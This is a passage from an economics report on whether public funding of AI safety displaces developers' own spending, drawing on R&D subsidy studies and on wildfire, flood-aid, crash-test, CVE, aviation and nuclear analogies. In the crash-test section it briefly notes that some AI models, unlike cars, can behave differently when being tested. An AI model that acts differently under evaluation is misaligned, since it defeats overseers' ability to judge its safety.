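An agency's promise not to provide a safety tool is hard to believe when the public bears the harm of going without it. Suppose the public loses 30 every year without the tool. If the developer has built nothing after a year, the agency can spend 10 to prevent another loss of 30. Unless a law or a budget rule prevents it, the agency will probably pay for the tool, and the developer knows this. The promise is easier to believe if the public would lose little in the meantime, or if the agency has already committed its money and staff to other work.

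Keeping the promise can also be a bad gamble. If the developer builds its tool, the agency saves 10. If the developer does not and the agency stays out for the full two years, the public loses 30 a year, or 60 in total, and the agency still has to pay for the tool. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if the agency is at least 86% sure that the developer will build. If the public would lose only 12 a year, the agency would need to be about 71% sure.

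Even if companies invest first, they may put less effort into the work afterwards. Attanasi, Boun My and colleagues (2020), in *Private investment with social benefits under uncertainty*, studied long-term projects that a private investor helps fund and then manages. In their experiment, public money increased private contributions more when it covered part of the investor's costs than when it raised the investor's returns. But under both arrangements, investors put less effort into managing the project if the public money came after their own contribution. The paper's model can explain this if investors strongly dislike risk. A developer might likewise build a test site to qualify for public support and then run it badly.

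An agency has the best case for waiting when an accident would badly hurt the developer itself, because a developer that expects no public help would then have good reason to pay for safety. For rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people, waiting would probably leave the public at risk and bring in little private money.

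## What does the evidence on public research funding show?

The models so far allow crowding-out rates from below 0 to above 1, so only evidence can narrow the range. Most of the evidence concerns research and development (R&D), which governments fund in both companies and universities. Since at least 1957, economists have studied whether this money replaces private spending, and they still disagree.

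### Why subsidised companies spend more anyway

Estimating a crowding-out rate means comparing what a subsidised company spent with what it would have spent without the subsidy, which nobody can observe. Unsubsidised companies are an imperfect comparison because governments tend to fund promising fields and capable companies, which would probably have spent more than others even without a subsidy.

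Comparing the R&D spending of subsidised and unsubsidised companies can be misleading. In *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?*, Lach (2000) reports that in 1995 Israeli manufacturers with a government subsidy spent an average of 8.7 million shekels of their own money on R&D, compared with 1.3 million for those without one. This more than sixfold difference may overstate the effect of the subsidies, because the subsidised companies had twice as many employees and most had also received a subsidy the year before.

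Lach then compared only companies that had received no subsidy the previous year. The 11 that received one in 1995 typically spent about the same as the 51 that didn't. In 1994 the new recipients seemed to spend about twice as much as the others, and in 1993 about a third less, but the groups were so small that chance could explain all of these differences.

Comparing each company with itself over time removes some of the problem. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) describes a 1984 study by Lichtenberg in which American companies with more government R&D contracts also spent more of their own money on R&D. When Lichtenberg looked at changes within each company, the relationship turned negative. The contracts had apparently gone to companies that always did a lot of research. Errors in the data could have pushed this second result downwards,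 so it is not conclusive either.

David and colleagues reviewed 33 sets of results and found that 11 reported public funding displacing private investment. These included 9 of the 19 from studies of companies or parts of companies, but only 2 of the 14 from studies of whole industries or countries. The difference arises partly because a breakthrough such as gene splicing attracts public and private money to the same industry at the same time, which looks as if public funding increased private investment even if neither affected the other. However, studies of single companies can miss the benefits that public research brings to other companies.

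David and colleagues did not calculate an average rate because the programmes were so different, and they doubted that a single correct answer exists. Later studies have found displacement less often, but their results still vary with the type of support and the type of company.

### One grant programme, two answers

The US Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program gives grants to companies with fewer than 500 employees without requiring them to contribute their own money. *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) examines whether these grants increase companies' research or simply go to companies that already do more of it. To separate these possibilities, Wallsten used the total SBIR budget from which each company could have won awards. A bigger budget makes a company likely to win more award money, but should not otherwise change what it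 spends on research.

Wallsten concluded that the grants displaced private R&D almost dollar for dollar. However, he had spending figures only for publicly listed companies, which made up 81 of his 481 observations. Listed companies can raise money from investors more easily than most small businesses can, so they are the least likely to need a grant.

In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) made a more convincing comparison, among companies that applied for SBIR grants from the US Department of Energy. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win. Each competition has, on average, 11 applicants and fewer than two awards. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so any later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

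The first grant, worth up to $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an earlier draft of the study, reports a rise from 10% to 19%. In a follow-up for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (2019), Howell used data on more than 4,500 applicants and found that winning also increased a company's number of employees by about 19%.

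Howell thinks the effect probably does not come from investors treating the award as a sign of quality. *The causal effects of R&D grants*, a study of a European programme modelled on SBIR, also finds that grants increased companies' investment and their chance of later raising private equity. European companies that received an official quality label but no money did not do better.

Wallsten and Howell may both be right about the companies they studied. Howell found larger effects for companies short of finance. Her research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, adds that SBIR awards seem to displace private investment at larger companies that win many of them.

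Howell did not measure companies' own R&D spending, so her results do not give a crowding-out rate. She also compared winners with losers, so the winners' gains would overstate the increase in total private investment if some of that money would otherwise have gone to losers.

More money did not produce proportionally larger effects. The first grant led to about 30 additional patents per company, weighted by how often later patents cited them. A second grant of up to $1 million led to about 20, or roughly a tenth as many per dollar, and had no clear effect on employment or revenue. Nearly 40% of first-round winners did not apply for the second grant, and those that had raised venture capital were especially likely to skip it. One reason was that the rules excluded companies that were more than half owned by investors.

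### What happens to a company's other projects

A grant for one project can affect the rest of a company's research, and Lach sets out the possible effects in a simple framework. Suppose a project costs 10 and the state pays half.

| Effect of the subsidy | Company's own spending | Total research | Crowding-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company does the project, which it would otherwise have dropped | +5 | +10 | −1 |
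| The company would have done the project anyway | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| It does the new project, but closes another costing 8 to free up staff | −3 | +2 | 0.6 |
| It would have done the project anyway, and can now also afford another costing 8 | +3 | +8 | −0.6 |

In the last row, the company saves only 5, so it has to find the other 3 elsewhere. The award may help it raise that money.

Israel's R&D subsidy programme was likely to fund many projects that companies would have done anyway, because its main agency had to support every project that met its criteria and could not rank them. The agency usually paid half the cost, and successful companies repaid the money through royalties. *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (Lach, published in 2002) finds that each shekel of subsidy led small companies to spend 11 more shekels of their own. For large companies, the effect was negative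 but not statistically significant. Because large companies received most of the money, the average effect was an increase of 0.23 shekels per shekel of subsidy, which was not statistically different from zero. In the 2000 version of the paper, the average increase was 0.41 shekels.

The figure of 11 shekels is hard to take literally. According to the 2000 version of the paper, subsidies covered 30% to 35% of R&D spending at the average subsidised company with up to 100 employees. Such a company spent only about two shekels of its own for each shekel of subsidy, so each subsidy shekel can't typically have added 11. The difference between small and large companies is more believable than the exact figure.

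British data show a similar contrast. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* (Ugur) followed 43,650 companies from 1998 to 2012 and weighted the unsubsidised ones so that, as a group, they resembled the subsidised ones. Subsidies were less likely to lead to additional R&D if they supported basic research or went to companies that were larger, older or already did a lot of research. More than 85% of the money went to large, old and research-intensive companies that did no additional R&D in return. Weighting cannot correct for differences the data do not record, such as the quality of a company's ideas.

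Public funding can also leave established companies' own R&D spending unchanged. In a study reported by David and colleagues, Klette and Moen found that when Norway matched spending by high-technology businesses, the businesses paid their half out of their normal R&D budgets. Their own spending stayed the same, so total research spending rose by the amount of the grant. Klette and Moen also found signs of a permanent increase in R&D.

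### Contracts and tax relief

Under a research contract, the government pays a company for results it wants to use, and it may later buy the finished product. Companies therefore have a reason to invest their own money to win the contract or the sales that follow. Levy and Terleckyj found that in the US economy from 1949 to 1981, an additional dollar of public contract research was associated with another 27 cents of private R&D. But Lichtenberg found that the effect of contracts disappeared once he accounted for how much the government bought from each company. The prospect of sales may have encouraged private spending more than the research money did.

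The effect of public funding also depends on how tightly the government specifies the work. The US Air Force ran ordinary SBIR competitions on narrow technical topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, alongside open ones in which companies could propose anything the Air Force might need. According to the NBER summary, winning an open competition increased a company's chance of raising venture capital and of having the military adopt its technology, while winning an ordinary one had no measurable effect on either. The open competitions attracted more startups, but they also worked better among companies that had applied to both kinds.

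With tax relief, the company chooses the project. The relief lowers the cost of research, so David and colleagues would not expect companies to cut their R&D budgets in response, but they do expect companies to favour projects that earn returns soon over exploratory ones that would benefit society more.

Companies and investors can also claim tax relief for things they would have done anyway. Many US states give tax credits to people who invest in startups. Howell and four colleagues found that these credits increased the number of recorded investments by about 18%, but did not seem to lead to more high-technology companies or jobs. Some of the new investments were ordinary stakes held by insiders or relatives, relabeled as "angel investments". A tax credit for AI safety could have the same problem if developers reclassified routine product testing as safety research.

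### Research that any company can use

Shared safety infrastructure is more like open research than like a grant to one company. The best evidence comes from medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest single funder. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied how NIH grants affected patents held by drug and biotechnology companies between 1980 and 2012.

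Expert committees score applications to the NIH, and each of its institutes funds them, starting with the best-scoring, until its money runs out. Suppose ten applications in one research area fall close to the cutoff. If about half of such applications usually succeed, the area can expect five grants. If seven succeed, it gets a windfall of two grants, for reasons that probably have little to do with how promising the area is. Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate the effect of additional money.

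"Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting" found that another $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 additional private patents, about half of them for diseases other than the one the funding targeted. The count includes all private patents in related areas, even those that did not build directly on NIH research. If a company abandoned a project because the NIH was funding similar work, the count would fall, so the result already accounts for displaced patents. It does not show whether companies spent more or less on research, because public research could help a company avoid dead ends and get more patents from a smaller budget.

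David and colleagues report that Toole studied drug companies and found that a 10% larger stock of public basic research was followed by about 5% more private R&D spending, but only after six to eight years. If publicly funded AI safety research took as long to have an effect, developers would replace their models many times before they spent more on safety.

Shared facilities can reduce companies' own research spending. Irwin and Klenow found that US semiconductor companies spent less on R&D when they joined a research consortium with government support, apparently because they no longer needed to duplicate each other's work. The lower spending does not necessarily mean that they did less useful research. The consortium is probably the closest parallel to several developers using one set of safety tests.

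### When the public money stops

In interviews with 25 companies doing energy research, Mansfield and Switzer found that the loss of a dollar of public money reduced private spending by 44 cents over three years, while an extra dollar raised it by only 6 cents over two. If public money simply replaced private money, companies would have spent more after a cut. The sample is small, but it suggests that a government can't count on companies to take over a programme it abandons.

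When American university researchers lost federal funding, private funders provided money instead, according to a study of staff at 22 universities by Howell and four co-authors. The researchers then published less, especially basic research, and were about half as likely to found a high-technology startup, but twice as likely to appear as inventors on a patent. Private funders often used contracts to keep control of the results. If developers took over a public safety programme in the same way, spending might not fall, but outsiders might lose access to the findings.

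### Higher pay without more research

Public funding can displace private research even when companies do not cut their budgets. Training a researcher takes years, so in the short run government and companies compete for much the same people. David and colleagues describe work by Goolsbee (1998), who found that increases in US public R&D spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers. He suggested that much of the money was a windfall for them and that their higher pay crowded out private research.

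Suppose companies employ 1,000 safety researchers at £100,000 each, and the state then spends £21 million on researchers of its own.

| | Pay | Companies employ | State employs | Total | Companies spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £100,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | £100m |
| Fixed supply, fixed company budgets | £121,000 | 826 | 174 | 1,000 | £100m |
| Fixed supply, companies pay to keep staff | £139,000 | 849 | 151 | 1,000 | £118m |
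| Supply grows by 1% for each 1% rise in pay | £110,000 | 909 | 191 | 1,100 | £100m |

In the second row, private spending does not change, so the crowding-out rate measured in money is 0. But every researcher the state hires comes from a company, so the total amount of research does not increase. In the third row, pay rises by 39% and companies cut their staff by only 15%, so their spending rises by £18 million. This looks like strong crowding in, but companies have 151 fewer researchers. In the last row, 100 more people enter the field, but more than half of the state's £21 million still goes into higher pay.

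Wages may therefore explain some of the apparent crowding in at the country level, as David and colleagues point out. Studies that compare two companies in the same labour market avoid most of this problem, since both face the same market wages. Howell found that winning an SBIR grant raised average pay at a company by about 11%. But the extra pay went especially to long-serving employees, who had apparently accepted low pay while the company was short of cash, so this was not a general rise in salaries.

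Over time, higher pay attracts more people into research, and public grants train some of them. Funding doctoral students should therefore displace less private research than funding the hiring of experienced staff. Tools that save researchers' time displace almost none. The shortage of researchers matters for AI safety because governments and developers already compete for the same staff.

### Do these results apply to AI safety?

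The small energy companies that gained most from SBIR grants needed money to develop something they could sell. Frontier developers are rarely short of finance, so a grant would seldom let them take on a safety project they couldn't otherwise afford. They are also large and do a lot of research, like the companies that responded least in Britain, although most are much younger than those companies.

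A grant could still change a developer's choice if the project is worth slightly less to the developer than it costs. Suppose a safety project costs 10 and the state offers to pay half. If the project is worth 12 to the developer, the developer would have funded it anyway and saves 5. If it is worth 7, the developer goes ahead only because of the grant, and spends 5 of its own money. If it is worth 2, as research on a rare disaster might be, the developer refuses even at half price. Matching grants therefore increase private spending only on projects worth between 5 and 10 to the developer. For the project worth 2, the state would have to pay at least 8, but this would displace no private spending.

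When safety research has low commercial returns, companies spend less on it, so public funding has less private spending to displace. Low returns also make public funding less likely to increase private spending. Drug companies build on public research because they can patent and sell the result. An AI developer has a similar reason to build on research that makes its chatbot more accurate, but much less reason to follow up a method for detecting rare forms of deception. If public funding does lead companies to spend more, they may put the new money into better products, and total private R&D figures would not show whether any of it made models safer.

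The SBIR results apply more directly to startups that make safety tools and sell them to developers. A small grant could help such a startup build a working product and attract investors. Developers might then buy the tool and close the in-house team doing the same work, so growth among suppliers would not prove that developers were spending more on safety.

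## What happened in other fields where the state supplied protection or testing?

Governments fight wildfires, compensate flood victims and crash-test cars, and the people and companies affected have had decades to adjust. Private effort tends to fall when the state protects people or pays for their losses, but companies have often responded by making their products safer when a public or shared body tests them or collects reports of failures. Part of this difference may arise because studies of aid mostly count money, while studies of testing mostly look at changes to products. A company can redesign a product without spending more on safety overall.

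### Free firefighting for remote houses

In the western United States, the federal and state governments pay most of the cost of fighting large wildfires, but homeowners and local authorities decide where and how to build. Baylis and Boomhower (2019), in *Moral Hazard, Wildfires, and the Economic Incidence of Natural Disasters*, estimated how much this free protection is worth by comparing the cost of fighting fires that started in the same national forest but at different distances from the nearest home. A fire that started within 5 kilometres of a home would have cost about 90% less to fight if there had been no homes within 40 kilometres.

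They then used data on 4,581 fires and 9.1 million homes to divide these extra costs among the homes at risk. For half the homes, the expected cost of all future firefighting is below $500. For about 11,000 homes in the most fire-prone and thinly populated areas, it averages 36% of the home's price.

Remote homes get the largest subsidy because firefighting is largely non-rivalrous, meaning that stopping a fire to save one house also protects its neighbours at little extra cost. Compared with a fire that threatens no homes, one that threatens 300 costs about five times as much to fight, and one that threatens more than 10,000 costs only about six and a half times as much.

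In the most exposed areas, a home that sells for $100,000 would cost $136,000 if the buyer also had to pay for the expected firefighting. Free protection therefore takes about a quarter off the full cost. Baylis and Boomhower assume, based on earlier housing studies, that each 1% off the price leads to about 1% more building. On that assumption, free firefighting has increased the number of homes by up to 27% in the most exposed areas and by 2.3%, or about 84,000 homes, across all high-risk areas.

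Building more homes in dangerous places is a form of risk compensation. Crowding out would mean homeowners spend less on protections such as fire-resistant roofs or clearing brush. Baylis and Boomhower's model predicts they will spend too little, because they ignore the firefighting costs that a safer house would save the state. But the data do not include homeowners' spending, and other research attributes their low spending to poor information. The study is therefore good evidence of the incentive's size but weak evidence of how people respond to it.

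The episode also shows how hard it can be to start charging for protection that had been free. In 2014 California introduced a fee of about $150 a year for homes in the area the state fire service protects. Homeowners disliked it, and the state suspended it in 2017. Even while it was in force, the fee gave people little reason to avoid the most dangerous places, because almost everyone paid the same amount.

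For AI, the closest equivalent would be a government emergency team that contains the damage when a model causes harm. A developer that counted on such a team might release models into riskier settings. But a homeowner who clears brush protects their own house, while much of a developer's disaster prevention protects other people. Developers therefore probably do less of it to begin with, which leaves less for the state to displace.

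### Disaster aid and flood insurance

After a flood, US households with uninsured damage can apply for federal grants. *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) compared these grants with household flood insurance purchases between 2000 and 2011. Grants reduced the average cover households bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000, or about 3%.

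The fall in cover is larger than the average flood grant of $2,984, but this does not mean the crowding-out rate is above 1. Cover is the most an insurer would pay out, and the household pays only a small premium for it. If $1,000 of cover cost $5 a year, buying $4,500 less would save about $22 a year.

Places with little insurance need more aid after a flood, so simply comparing aid with insurance cover would confuse cause and effect. *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2013), an earlier version that covers only Florida, avoids this by using differences in aid that come from politics. More aid goes out in election years and to places that could decide the election, and neither should affect demand for insurance in any other way. In this version, cover fell by nearly $18,700 in the areas with the largest grants but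 rose by more than $20,500 in those with the smallest. Kousky and colleagues suggest that people who received little aid realised they couldn't rely on it.

The number of households with insurance didn't fall, probably because the government requires many aid recipients to buy a policy. Government loans, which households have to repay, had no systematic effect on how much insurance people bought.

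Another study, *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US*, finds that counties had 5.2% more flood policies and 4.6% more insured value in the year after a federal payout. Both findings can be true. A flood frightens people into buying insurance, and the purchase requirement adds policies, so the number of policies can rise even if aid itself makes insurance less attractive.

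These studies measure what people buy after they receive aid, but the Samaritan's dilemma is about people who expect aid before anything goes wrong. Households that had always expected help may already have had too little insurance, and the studies would not detect this. Insurance also pays for damage without preventing it, so the results are better evidence on whether developers would buy liability insurance if the state compensated victims of AI accidents than on whether they would cut back on testing.

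### Charities that stop asking for money

The best-measured case of displacement comes from charities. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used the tax returns of 8,062 US charities, such as food banks and housing groups, from 1985 to 2002. A simple analysis suggests that government grants have almost no effect on private donations, but it can miss displacement because events such as hurricanes can increase both. Andreoni and Payne therefore looked only at changes in grants that they could link to the seniority of each state's members of Congress.

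By this method, an extra $1,000 in grants reduced donations by $757 and fundraising spending by $141. Each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in about $5.64, so this cut alone would reduce donations by about $800, slightly more than the actual fall. Donations fell because charities asked for less, not because donors turned away from charities that received grants. After adding back the savings on fundraising, a charity had $384 more to spend for each $1,000 it received in grants.

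The estimated crowding-out rate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.3. Leaving out charities concerned with crime and legal matters lowers the central estimate to 0.55, while adding environmental charities raises it to 1.26. The method also depends on the surprising finding that states with more senior politicians received smaller grants. Andreoni and Payne offer possible explanations, but only after seeing this result.

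Something similar could happen inside an AI developer. A safety team has to ask managers for money each year, and it may ask for less if a public agency lends it testers. Its budget would then shrink even though no executive had decided to rely on the state. The parallel is closer for independent organisations that test AI models and depend on donations, because a public grant could lead them to put less effort into private fundraising.

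### Cars built to pass the test

The US government has published crash-test results for new cars since around 1980. According to *The US invented life-saving car safety ratings. Now they're useless*, an article hosted by a child-safety group, most cars failed at first, and car makers then began designing them to pass at 35 miles per hour instead of 30. A car carries about 36% more energy at the higher speed. GAO, the US government's audit office, also reports that average ratings for frontal and side crashes improved.

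The clearest evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a private body that insurers fund. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, as when a car clips a tree. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* reports that 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters earned a good rating afterwards. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* compares eight models before and after their redesign. After the redesign, the crash pushed the car's structure 6 to 45 centimetres less far into the space where people sit.

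The new designs probably saved lives. *IIHS small overlap front crash test makes impact* reports that drivers of cars with a good rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. The comparison accounts for the car's type and weight and the driver's characteristics, but companies whose cars did well in this test may also have made them safer in ways the test didn't measure.

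None of this shows what car makers spent on safety. They clearly put money into the redesigns, but they may have taken it from other safety work, and they might have made some of the changes without the test. As *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014) points out, publishing results should change nothing if buyers already know which cars are safe. Car buyers can't judge this for themselves, and customers of AI developers are in much the same position.

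Ratings can also stop working as cars improve. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) complained of "starflation" in the government programme, with most vehicles getting almost the same rating. A car maker then has little to gain from doing better. The industry seems to want harder or broader tests. Writing for the car makers' association in *Vehicle safety is changing. NHTSA's NCAP should too*, Bozzella (2025) says that government ratings encourage companies to score higher, and calls for an update to the programme. The association's members might also prefer ratings to binding rules, so his support is not independent evidence that the ratings work.

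### Only the side that the test covers

Car makers mostly improved the driver's side, which was the side the IIHS tested. The institute later ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings. Only one did equally well, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Concerned Vehicles with Good Driver-Side Crash Protection May Leave Passengers at Risk* (2016).

Improving the driver's side first was not necessarily cheating. Toyota explained in *IIHS finds front passenger gets less crash protection, may add new test* that it did so because this was quicker than redesigning both sides. The institute had encouraged this as a temporary measure, since every car on the road has a driver but many have no passenger. It now requires equal protection on both sides for its top rating, according to Gardner Business Media's *IIHS Toughens Small-Overlap Barrier Crash Test*.

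An AI developer could respond to a public test in the same way, by fixing the failures it measures and leaving similar ones alone. The gap was easier to find in cars because the institute only had to reverse the test, and because a car, unlike some AI models, cannot behave differently when someone is testing it.

Buyers also learn little from crash ratings about harm to people outside the car. A heavier vehicle protects its own occupants better in a collision but does more damage to the other vehicle. Current ratings assume that both vehicles weigh the same. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, estimate that ratings that took weight into account would encourage car makers to build heavier vehicles, adding about 7% to the typical weight of new ones. Giving buyers more information about their own safety could therefore make the roads more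 dangerous for everyone else.

This matters more for AI than the success of the 2012 test. Ratings have improved car safety largely because the people who read them also ride in the cars. Someone who buys access to an AI model would rarely be the one harmed if a criminal used it to attack a hospital, so the developer might lose few sales over a poor rating for that risk.

### A catalogue that nearly lost its funding

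Computer security depends on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of known software flaws. Each flaw gets its own number, so that a software company, its customers and a government agency know they are discussing the same one. The US government has paid for the list since it began, and MITRE, a non-profit, runs it under contract.

The public list of software flaws is useful largely because of the private work built on it. Security companies sell tools that scan a customer's computers for the listed flaws, and several hundred organisations, including large software companies, assign the numbers for flaws in their own products or fields. A public entry also puts pressure on a company to fix its product, since customers can see the flaw. Nobody knows how much companies would have spent on their own lists without the public one, so we can't say how much private spending it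 replaced. But a single list is more useful than several competing ones, and much of the money companies saved would have gone on duplicate work.

In April 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the programme, extended MITRE's CVE contract the evening before it was due to expire. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reports that MITRE had warned that a lapse could have serious consequences for the whole field. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* values the contract at $57.8 million and says the extension would last 11 months, until March 2026.

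Just before the extension, some of the programme's board members announced a plan to move it to a new non-profit, the CVE Foundation. They had long worried about its dependence on the government, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Private users could evidently organise a response, but after more than 25 years of free service they had no funded replacement ready. The government extended the funding so quickly that nobody found out whether they would have paid for one.

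Socket's *CISA extends MITRE contract* (2025) noted that the extension didn't settle who should run the CVE programme in the long term. In March 2026, CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had agreed a new contract without the looming expiry date. Unnamed sources said the programme now seemed to have a protected place in CISA's budget. If so, the crisis led to firmer public funding rather than a private takeover.

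Even when the list itself is secure, public staff time limits how much analysis the state can provide. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another US agency, adds information to the entries, such as the severity of each flaw. Socket reports that NIST will stop doing this for most entries because companies and researchers are reporting so many flaws. Users will have to do that analysis themselves or buy it, so private spending may rise because a public service has shrunk.

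AI developers could come to depend on a public testing tool in the same way. The tool might displace little spending in any one year, but after a decade few developers would still have the staff to replace it.

### When nobody pays for a shared tool

OpenSSL is free software that websites use to encrypt their traffic. By 2014 it protected a large share of the web, including the services of some of the world's richest companies. Yet the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations and got most of its income from consulting contracts. It had one full-time developer. That April, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the software for two years. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. About one in six secure web servers were vulnerable.

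Within weeks, about a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to a fund for neglected software of this kind. Any of them could easily have paid the whole bill earlier. In models where the party with the most to gain pays at once, everyone knows what the good is worth, but few executives can have known how much their companies depended on a project with one full-time employee.

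Suppose a government had started paying $500,000 a year for security checks on OpenSSL in 2012. The programme could have displaced at most about $2,000 a year in donations, a crowding-out rate of 0.004. But if the checks had caught Heartbleed early, the companies that pledged a combined $1.2 million a year after Heartbleed would probably never have done so, and this loss would not have appeared in any comparison of budgets before and after the programme began.

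The case resembles shared tools for AI safety quite closely, because a few large companies relied on something that any of them could have funded. It is less informative about developers' safety work on their own models. Software companies spent heavily on securing their own products at the time, because they couldn't leave that to anyone else.

### Reports from the cockpit

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, pilots at another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

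The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, responded by setting up a national system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over running the system, while the FAA continued to pay for it. NASA removes names before it adds reports to a public database. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional breach if the pilot reports it within ten days.

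Airlines have since built their own reporting programmes, and many analyse data from every flight for signs of danger. A newer government-funded programme combines this information across airlines, and would be of little use if they stopped collecting it. This is consistent with public work complementing airlines' own safety investment, although they might have built their programmes without public help.

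The FAA has reported that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But in those years airlines also bought better aircraft, installed systems that warn of high ground and followed new rules, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from shared reports.

An airline may also have stronger reasons than an AI developer to act on a report. A crash kills its own customers and staff, destroys its aircraft and frightens away passengers. Airlines do not usually compete by claiming to be safer than their rivals, which makes it easier for them to share bad news. An AI developer that reported a near miss might reveal how its model works or how far ahead it is.

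### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

The US nuclear industry paid for its own shared safety body. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Later that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and rate each plant roughly every two years. The institute doesn't publish the ratings, but the heads of the companies learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the results when it sets premiums.

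Operators had good reason to pay for inspections of each other's plants. The accident had led to tighter regulation and public opposition for all of them, including those whose plants had run safely. Federal law also makes every operator contribute, now by more than $150 million per reactor, if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's insurance. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute describes the operators as hostages of each other.

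Even so, peer pressure was not always enough. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the government regulator shut the plant after learning operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's board how poorly management had responded, and senior executives left. The institute had far more influence once the regulator had shown it would close a plant.

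Emergency reactor shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the mid-1990s. The regulator introduced many new rules over the same period, so the decline can't be attributed to the institute alone. The case also doesn't measure crowding out, because the state never offered to do the institute's work for free. It shows that an industry can create shared safety infrastructure when the state regulates and the companies pay. If the government had supplied free inspectors in 1979, operators might never have founded the institute.

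Nuclear power is the closest match to frontier AI in one respect, because a small number of large companies could do great harm to people who never chose the risk. But its market was very different. Most operators in 1979 were local monopolies that sold electricity at regulated prices, so they did not compete for each other's customers and could usually recover safety costs through household bills. AI developers do compete for customers, so a developer that helps another find its weaknesses is helping a competitor.

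### Why aid and testing have different effects

Aid such as free fire protection or a flood grant reduces what a household loses by failing to prepare. A test or report does not reduce the loss, but it reveals the danger. If people who learn of the danger can punish the company responsible, the company loses more by neglecting safety.

| | What a failure costs the company | Who sees the findings | Who can act on them |
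|---|---|---|---|
| Crash ratings | Sales and reputation | Everyone | Car buyers |
| Catalogue of software flaws | Customers and repair costs | Everyone | Customers and government agencies |
| Pilots' reports | Aircraft, staff and passengers | Everyone, without names | Airlines and their regulator |
| Nuclear inspections | Possibly a whole power station | Mainly operators and their insurer | Other operators, the insurer and the regulator |

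The nuclear case shows that findings don't have to be fully published, as long as they reach someone with both a reason and the power to demand changes. Publication alone can fail, as it did when nearly all cars had similar star ratings.

The company's potential losses seem to matter most. Car makers, airlines and nuclear operators all stood to lose customers or equipment, so information about risks gave them a reason to spend on safety. An AI developer's losses will depend on the type of harm. Customers might leave if a published test showed that the developer's model exposed their private data, but few would leave over a fault that helps someone attack strangers. For such faults, public testing would increase private spending only if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer such as the government could make ignoring the fault cost more than fixing it.

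## What has happened in AI so far?

The UK and the US set up the first government institutes for testing advanced AI models in late 2023. Developers have had only about three years to adjust to them, and the public budgets are still small. Most of the evidence comes from official spending plans, company announcements and press reports, and almost every change in developers' behaviour has more than one possible cause.

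### The British institute and its research fund

The UK's science and technology department (DSIT, 2025) budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to keep its work at the current level. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, but doesn't give the spending period. The new money would raise the annual budget by half if spread over four years, or triple it if spent in one.

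The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before release and publishes Inspect, its free evaluation software. British taxpayers pay for this work, and developers give the institute access to their models.

The institute also backs The Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. In its first round, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Its supporters include Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The fund's website doesn't list how much each supporter gave, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. Researchers can't count on the money every year, because the fund is closed to applications and no similar round is expected in 2026.

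### Smaller budgets in Washington and Brussels

The US counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. IFP, a US think tank, puts the center's actual funding for 2026 at about $15 million, because the center also has a government loan.

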